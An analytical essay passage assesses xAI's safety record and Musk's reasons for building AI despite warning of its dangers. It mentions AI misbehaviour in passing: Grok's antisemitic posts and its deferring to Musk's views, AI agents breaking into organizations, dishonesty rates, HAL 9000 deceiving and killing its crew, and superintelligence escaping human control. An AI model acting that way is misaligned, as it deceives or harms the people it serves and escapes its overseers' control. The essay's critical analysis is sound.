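The best-known comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk once helped to fund. Independent experts grade companies on evidence such as published policies, test results and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators in six areas, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Anthropic again got the top grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got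 a C, according to 蕃新聞's *AI 新里程* (2026), a Taiwanese article that gives no grade for xAI or any other company.

xAI can't easily dismiss the institute as hostile to its founder. It does hold companies to a demanding standard, and Fortune reported that its summer 2025 edition found no major company dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. xAI's D in December was therefore a poor grade in a class without good ones.

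Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows that all five of these companies had a framework by November 2025, so having one no longer set xAI apart. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic had its models carry out long virology tasks as agents. By contrast, the four tests of dangerous ability that xAI named in its August framework consisted mostly of questions, though one had models attempt hacking challenges.

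xAI's failure to say how much risk it will accept is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on 65 criteria, drawing on fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risks it would tolerate.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) was harsher about the risks to ordinary users, especially children. The nonprofit, which reviews media for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It also criticized Grok's age checks and content moderation. The rating supports the criticism of the image tool but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

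### Advisers, staff and the case for xAI

Musk chose a serious safety adviser in Hendrycks, who organized the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and helped create some of the tests xAI uses, including MASK. Hendrycks took a one-dollar salary and no shares, so he had little financial reason to be lenient with the company. But an adviser can only recommend, and xAI released Grok 4 without a model card while he held the role.

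The company seems to have had few people to carry out his advice. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. According to CNN, three people with senior roles in safety or model behavior left in the weeks before the image scandal. One former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Former employees may have grievances, but these accounts are consistent with the late documents and the slow response to the images.

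Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, left on better terms in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. He said a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had inspired him. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it is hiring safety researchers but does not say how many it has.

xAI's defenders can also point to its rivals. The best-known cases of AI agents breaking into real organizations in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a good grade as proof of safety. It is less useful as evidence that xAI is safer, because a company that tests its agents less, or discloses less, will also report fewer incidents.

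Musk's defense is that an AI that seeks the truth will be safer, and he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok has not always lived up to this. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes problems from the day Grok 4 launched in 2025, and users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had fixed this.

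xAI's later measurements are mixed. On its test for made-up claims, Grok 4.6 had an error rate of 1.7 percent, half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but higher than the 1.1 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the 0.98 percent of xAI's own older model, Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was also nearly three times as high as Grok 4.5's. All these rates are low, and xAI deserves credit for publishing results that made its new model look worse than its old one.

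## Whether being ignored justifies building AI while warning about it

Musk has explained several times why he owns an AI company despite being so worried about AI. In 2025 he told Joe Rogan that he had urged people for years to slow down, and that he eventually had to choose to "either be a spectator or a participant". According to Rude Vulture, he said a spectator could not really influence AI's direction, but a participant could try to build an AI "with good values that loves humanity".

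Musk gave Isaacson a similar explanation on a podcast in October 2026. In the Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that AI may still threaten humanity's survival but that no single person can stop a worldwide competition. He says that taking part is more meaningful than watching and might let him correct the technology from the inside.

His argument has six steps:

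1. AI could be catastrophic for humanity.
2. Musk tried to slow it down.
3. He failed, because people ignored him.
4. Others will build powerful AI whatever he does.
5. The result will be safer if he takes part than if he watches.
6. So he should build AI himself.

Even if people ignored every warning Musk gave, it would not follow that his building AI makes anyone safer. Adding another developer does not by itself make AI development less dangerous. He might reduce the danger if he could get other developers to agree on limits, but that would depend on his influence over them now, not on how they treated him before.

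### Whether anyone could stop the race

Musk tried less hard to slow AI down than his argument suggests. Until 2017 he mainly asked for oversight and more safety research, and he signed the 2023 pause letter without expecting anyone to agree to it. He also helped found OpenAI. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI*, he said he had created it as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly. Anthropic, which he called the current leader, later grew out of OpenAI. He said these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", though that wasn't really his intention.

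From this he concluded that every approach leads to faster AI. People could either be sad about that or "join the club", he said, a remark The News International also reported. He candidly admitted that his plan had backfired, but his experience supports only the narrower conclusion that founding an AI company to make AI safer had sped AI up. He had put much less money into the alternatives, giving safety research about a quarter of what he gave OpenAI.

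Musk is right that he could not have stopped AI alone. But the same is true of everyone else in the industry, and if they all reason as he does, the race will continue because each expects the others to keep going. Musk is one of the few people whose agreement a slowdown would need. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both backed a slower pace two months after the interview, which was a good opportunity to test whether the race was unstoppable, but Musk did not fully join them.

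Even if someone will certainly build a superintelligence, people can still affect how soon it arrives and how carefully its makers test it. Musk has to accept this, because otherwise he could achieve nothing by taking part.

### The stop button

Musk also told *The Economist* he sometimes thinks that people "probably shouldn't press" a stop button for AI even if they had one. His reason was that he expects AI to bring incredible abundance for everyone.

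If Musk would keep building AI even if everyone else offered to stop, then their refusal to heed his warnings can't be his reason for building it. His reason would be that he expects AI to turn out well, which any AI executive could say without having warned anyone.

He hedged the remark with "at times" and "perhaps". Stopping AI is also much more drastic than pausing or regulating it, so he could reject a stop button and still want AI to slow down. Or he may have changed his mind since 2023. If so, his argument could explain why he founded xAI but not why he is still expanding it. The Economist was suspicious of the timing and wrote that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

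Building AI is also not justified just because a good outcome is the most likely one. A person who plays Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers will probably survive, but the chance of death is about 17 percent, within the 10 to 20 percent range Musk has given for an AI disaster. His interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. According to IT之家, he said yes, supposing there was nothing he could do about it, and added that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely. But a passenger can refuse to board a rocket, while nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether it accepts the risk from AI.

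He had given a more personal answer at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." That may well be sincere, but he could also see it happen without building AI himself.

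### Why xAI should be first

Musk gave another reason in August 2026, when he first addressed the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI tools for programmers that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He reportedly told them that AI was sure to become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* takes this from a report in The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders.

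Landymore objected that if nobody will be able to control AI, it should not matter who builds it first. He compared Musk to someone who expects nuclear armageddon and so wants to build the biggest bomb before anyone else.

Musk's reason makes more sense if he wants to shape an AI's values rather than control it. In the July interview he said it would be conceited to think he could control an AI far more intelligent than himself, and that people should make sure it cares about them and has the right values. Parents similarly lose control of their children but still affect what kind of adults they become. If the first superintelligence keeps the values its makers gave it, who makes it matters a great deal.

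But this version of the argument works only if xAI reaches AGI first, and Musk testified at the 2026 trial that it probably would not. He also reportedly told the Cursor staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Every other company that trusts its own values can make the same argument, so all of them have a reason to hurry.

A company that is behind can still have some influence. It can invent a safety method that the leaders copy. Under Musk's plan for peer review, its engineers could find faults in rivals' models that a government inspector might miss. It could also use the Frontier Model Forum to share what it learns about threats.

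Musk may have more influence as a supplier. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). A company that sells computing on that scale could try to put safety conditions in the contract without having a chatbot of its own. But the sale also helps the company Musk considers the leader go faster.

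A company can also increase the danger from AI while trailing its rivals. Someone who wants an AI's help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough and poorly guarded. If xAI's safeguards are weaker than its rivals', it adds to this danger even if it ranks fifth. It also has a strong incentive to skip slow tests to catch up. Its late safety framework and poor grade from the Future of Life Institute do not suggest that it has resisted that incentive better than others.

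### Truth-seeking AI

Musk's case for xAI also depends on his idea of how to make AI safe. In April 2023 he said on Fox News that he was working on an AI called TruthGPT, which would seek the truth and try to understand the nature of the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He argued that humans, similarly, would not exterminate chimpanzees (The Decoder, 2023).

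He developed the idea at xAI's launch that July. He said the safest way to build an AI was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking", according to a transcript on Readwise. It would always try to reduce the gap between what it believed and what was true. He said it would also be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He compared humanity with the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids.

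By October 2026 Musk had added an argument about contradictions. He told Isaacson that developers who force an AI to accept two incompatible statements as true may drive it to a kind of madness. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to keep the purpose of the mission from them. It satisfies both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

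The HAL example supports a slightly different rule from the one Musk draws from it. HAL's makers had ordered it to deceive people, not given it false beliefs. An AI that understands the world perfectly can still deceive, and might even be better at it. It is sensible to want an AI to be honest with the people who oversee it, since they need to know what it is doing, but that is a separate aim from wanting it to discover the truth about the universe.

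The main objection to Musk's plan is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its makers intend. Developers can reward a model for answers that look curious and truthful, but this does not guarantee that the model wants to find the truth, or that it will behave the same way once it is much more capable. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this objection and cites Grok's "MechaHitler" posts as an example. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but Grok produced antisemitic posts instead.

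The objection is stronger than the example given for it. xAI blamed a different set of instructions for those posts, and in any case instructions that a model reads before answering are much easier to change than what it learned in training. But the supplement also cites a complaint that is closer to what the objection predicts: after trying to fix Grok's behavior by changing its instructions, Musk said the problem was deeper in the model.

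In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if xAI succeeded in making an AI that was curious above all else, it would be bad for humanity. He argues this even though he says he feels "deep affection" for the idea and finds it creepy to program one culture's morality into an AI.

But being curious about something is different from caring about its welfare. Scientists are curious about mice, and they breed them for experiments. A curious AI might want to study people in conditions they would hate, or might decide it could learn enough from only a few thousand of them.

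Musk's comparison with chimpanzees makes the problem worse for him. In the October interview he said that a superintelligence would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance instead of ruling them. Humans find chimpanzees fascinating, but the species is endangered, mainly because of hunting and forest loss, and people set up nature reserves because they are destroying so much of the land outside.

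A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, adds that the most common reason to want the truth is to make useful predictions in pursuit of some other goal. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would also need to understand physics, economics and human psychology. Its curiosity would be real, and it would not protect anyone. (The post's author was answering a friend, a fan of Musk, who thought the risk of extinction was not a problem because xAI would win the race.)

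Musk seems to have partly accepted that curiosity is not enough, since he now also says an AI should love humanity and want people to flourish. This is a better goal, but as with curiosity, nobody knows how to make sure a model has it.

He also told Isaacson that an AI might absorb the idea of conflict if it learns from texts full of stories about machines destroying humanity, so people in technology should give it a more hopeful picture of the future. If he is right, his own speeches about demons and killer robots may have made the problem slightly worse.

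### The case for a counterweight

A defender of xAI can argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who do not worry will build it. Those people will make all the technical decisions, and governments will turn to them for advice. Some safety research also requires access to the most capable models, which outsiders often cannot get. Refusing to build AI may therefore ease a worried person's conscience without making AI safer. This defense does not depend on xAI winning the race or on curiosity making AI safe.

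Several companies may also be safer than one. A single company with a large lead in AI could become extremely powerful. Musk feared this about Google, and OpenAI's other founders feared it about him. Competing companies can expose each other's mistakes, and an engineer who objects to a dangerous decision can leave for a rival.

Musk's defenders can add that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were already building large models when he founded xAI in 2023, so one more competitor probably sped up the race by less than OpenAI had in 2015. This is a fair point, but one more company also does less to prevent a monopoly when there are already four.

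OpenAI is the main evidence against the argument, because Musk and his co-founders started it for the same reasons. It did challenge Google, but it also turned to investors for the money it needed to compete, and Google rushed out its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and Musk founded xAI because he no longer trusted OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to be a careful alternative to an earlier one, and each joined the race to build AI.

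No one can know how the past ten years would have gone without OpenAI. Google might have moved almost as fast without it, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have done a lot of safety work that Google might not have done. So this history is good evidence that counterweight labs speed up the race, and weaker evidence that they make a catastrophe more likely overall.

Suppose, for illustration, that xAI has a 10 percent chance of building the first superintelligence, and that its system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 15 percent for a rival's. xAI's presence then reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this adds one point to the risk, the world is worse off by half a point. For a company that is unlikely to win, even a small effect on everyone else's speed can outweigh a large advantage in care,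 and xAI has not yet shown that it is more careful than its rivals.

### Credential, excuse and weapon

Musk sometimes presents his ignored warnings as a credential. At the trial he said he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, and that his brother had told him it was "a buzzkill", according to Axios. His early warnings show that he took the danger seriously before he had an AI company to promote, but they are weaker evidence that he knows how to run a safe laboratory. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk answered, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes its own model cards, so he may have been teasing Savitt for using an informal name for a system card.

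Using Musk's story of being ignored as an excuse implies that the people who did not listen share the blame for xAI. Some of them may deserve blame for the lack of regulation, but they did not decide to release Grok 4 without a safety report. Being ignored by the government in 2017 also did not force Musk to launch an image tool that digitally undressed people.

Musk also uses the story against rivals. Savitt suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Musk was alarmed by DeepMind when Page was about to control it and by OpenAI after he had left it, and he became more cheerful about AI after founding xAI. But he supported California's SB 1047, which would have bound his own company, and he had told Rogan five years before xAI existed that he was becoming fatalistic. A sincere person would also worry more about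 companies he could not influence, so the pattern alone does not show that Musk was pretending.

It is fairer to judge Musk by whether he holds xAI to the standards he sets for others. He told the jury that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and that OpenAI could not be safe because it was seeking a profit. xAI seeks a profit too, so by that standard it can't be safe either. Musk did not have to explain the difference at the trial, because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and securities rules limited what he could say.

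His joke at the All-In Summit in September 2026 has the same weakness. A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Musk told the audience to believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they say their models are extremely dangerous. He found it absurd that these companies then ask investors how many shares they want, and compared this to a mad game of four-dimensional chess, according to 澎湃新闻.

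Musk was right that his rivals' behavior looks odd. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a fortnight in June, both companies called for a worldwide slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. But Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, held its own public offering that month. Musk gave a speech at the event, which Fox Business posted on June 12 as *Elon Musk delivers emotional message on humanity's future* (2026). SpaceX was briefly worth $2.6 trillion. Musk later said that one reason for the offering was to let the public own a piece of the company (Advanced Television, *Musk*, 2026).

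He could point out that SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access, so its investors are buying more than AI. But the joke also undermines his own defense of xAI. If it is absurd to raise money for AI while warning about it, then it is also absurd to argue that a worried person should build AI as a counterweight, so that less careful people do not control it alone. Building AI takes a great deal of money, selling shares is an ordinary way to raise it, and a company that believes its product might kill everyone should tell its investors so.

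In November Musk was mocking Anthropic's fears again, as IBTimes UK reported, while SpaceX stood to receive about $15 billion a year from Anthropic.

### Inconsistency and trust

None of this shows that Musk's warning is wrong. Whether a superintelligence would escape human control depends on how such systems work and how well people can test them, and Musk's share offerings affect neither. People who can examine the evidence themselves, or hear the same warning from someone like Stuart Russell, don't need to decide whether Musk is sincere.

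Most people cannot examine the evidence about AI's danger, so they have to decide whom to trust. Musk asked for that trust in 2017, when he told US governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should be worried. If someone calls a technology terribly dangerous and then builds it, listeners may reasonably wonder whether he believes what he says or knows something reassuring that he has not mentioned.

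*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016) describes two large online surveys in which Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber measured how much such inconsistencies matter in the case of climate change. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transportation. The experimenters randomly varied the description of the researcher's own carbon footprint, so any difference in the answers must have come from that description or from chance.

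Participants found the researcher much less credible when the footprint was large, and said they were less likely to follow the advice. The effect was large whether or not participants thought climate change was important. In a 2019 follow-up, the same three authors found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. Speakers who had since cut their footprint recovered much of their credibility.

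Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested an explanation for reactions like these in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They proposed that listeners take a person's condemnation of a bad act as a sign that he does not commit it, so a hypocrite has misled them about his own conduct. In one of their five studies, 619 people read four stories about misconduct such as cheating on an exam and using performance-enhancing drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved.

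In other studies in the same paper, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who directly lied about their own behavior. But they did not think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned an act and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

The findings of Jordan and colleagues may work partly in Musk's favor. He builds AI openly, and he volunteered that founding OpenAI had sped up AI development. If the findings are right, listeners should mind this less than they would mind a secret AI company, which is roughly what he had when he signed the pause letter in March 2023. They should mind it more if he implies that xAI is unusually careful and they then learn about its safety record.

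Both sets of experiments are only a rough guide to Musk. The participants read about invented or unfamiliar people, whereas almost everyone already has an opinion of Musk, and one more inconsistency may not change it much. Attari, Krantz and Weber measured what people said they would do about their energy use, not what they did. The climate researcher in their first paper asked individuals to change habits that the researcher had not changed, while Musk mostly asked governments to regulate an industry. A company owner can consistently want a law that binds everyone and refuse to follow its rules while competitors don't, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. Musk can use that defense for his calls for regulation, but not for his statement at the trial that nobody building AGI should be doing it for profit.
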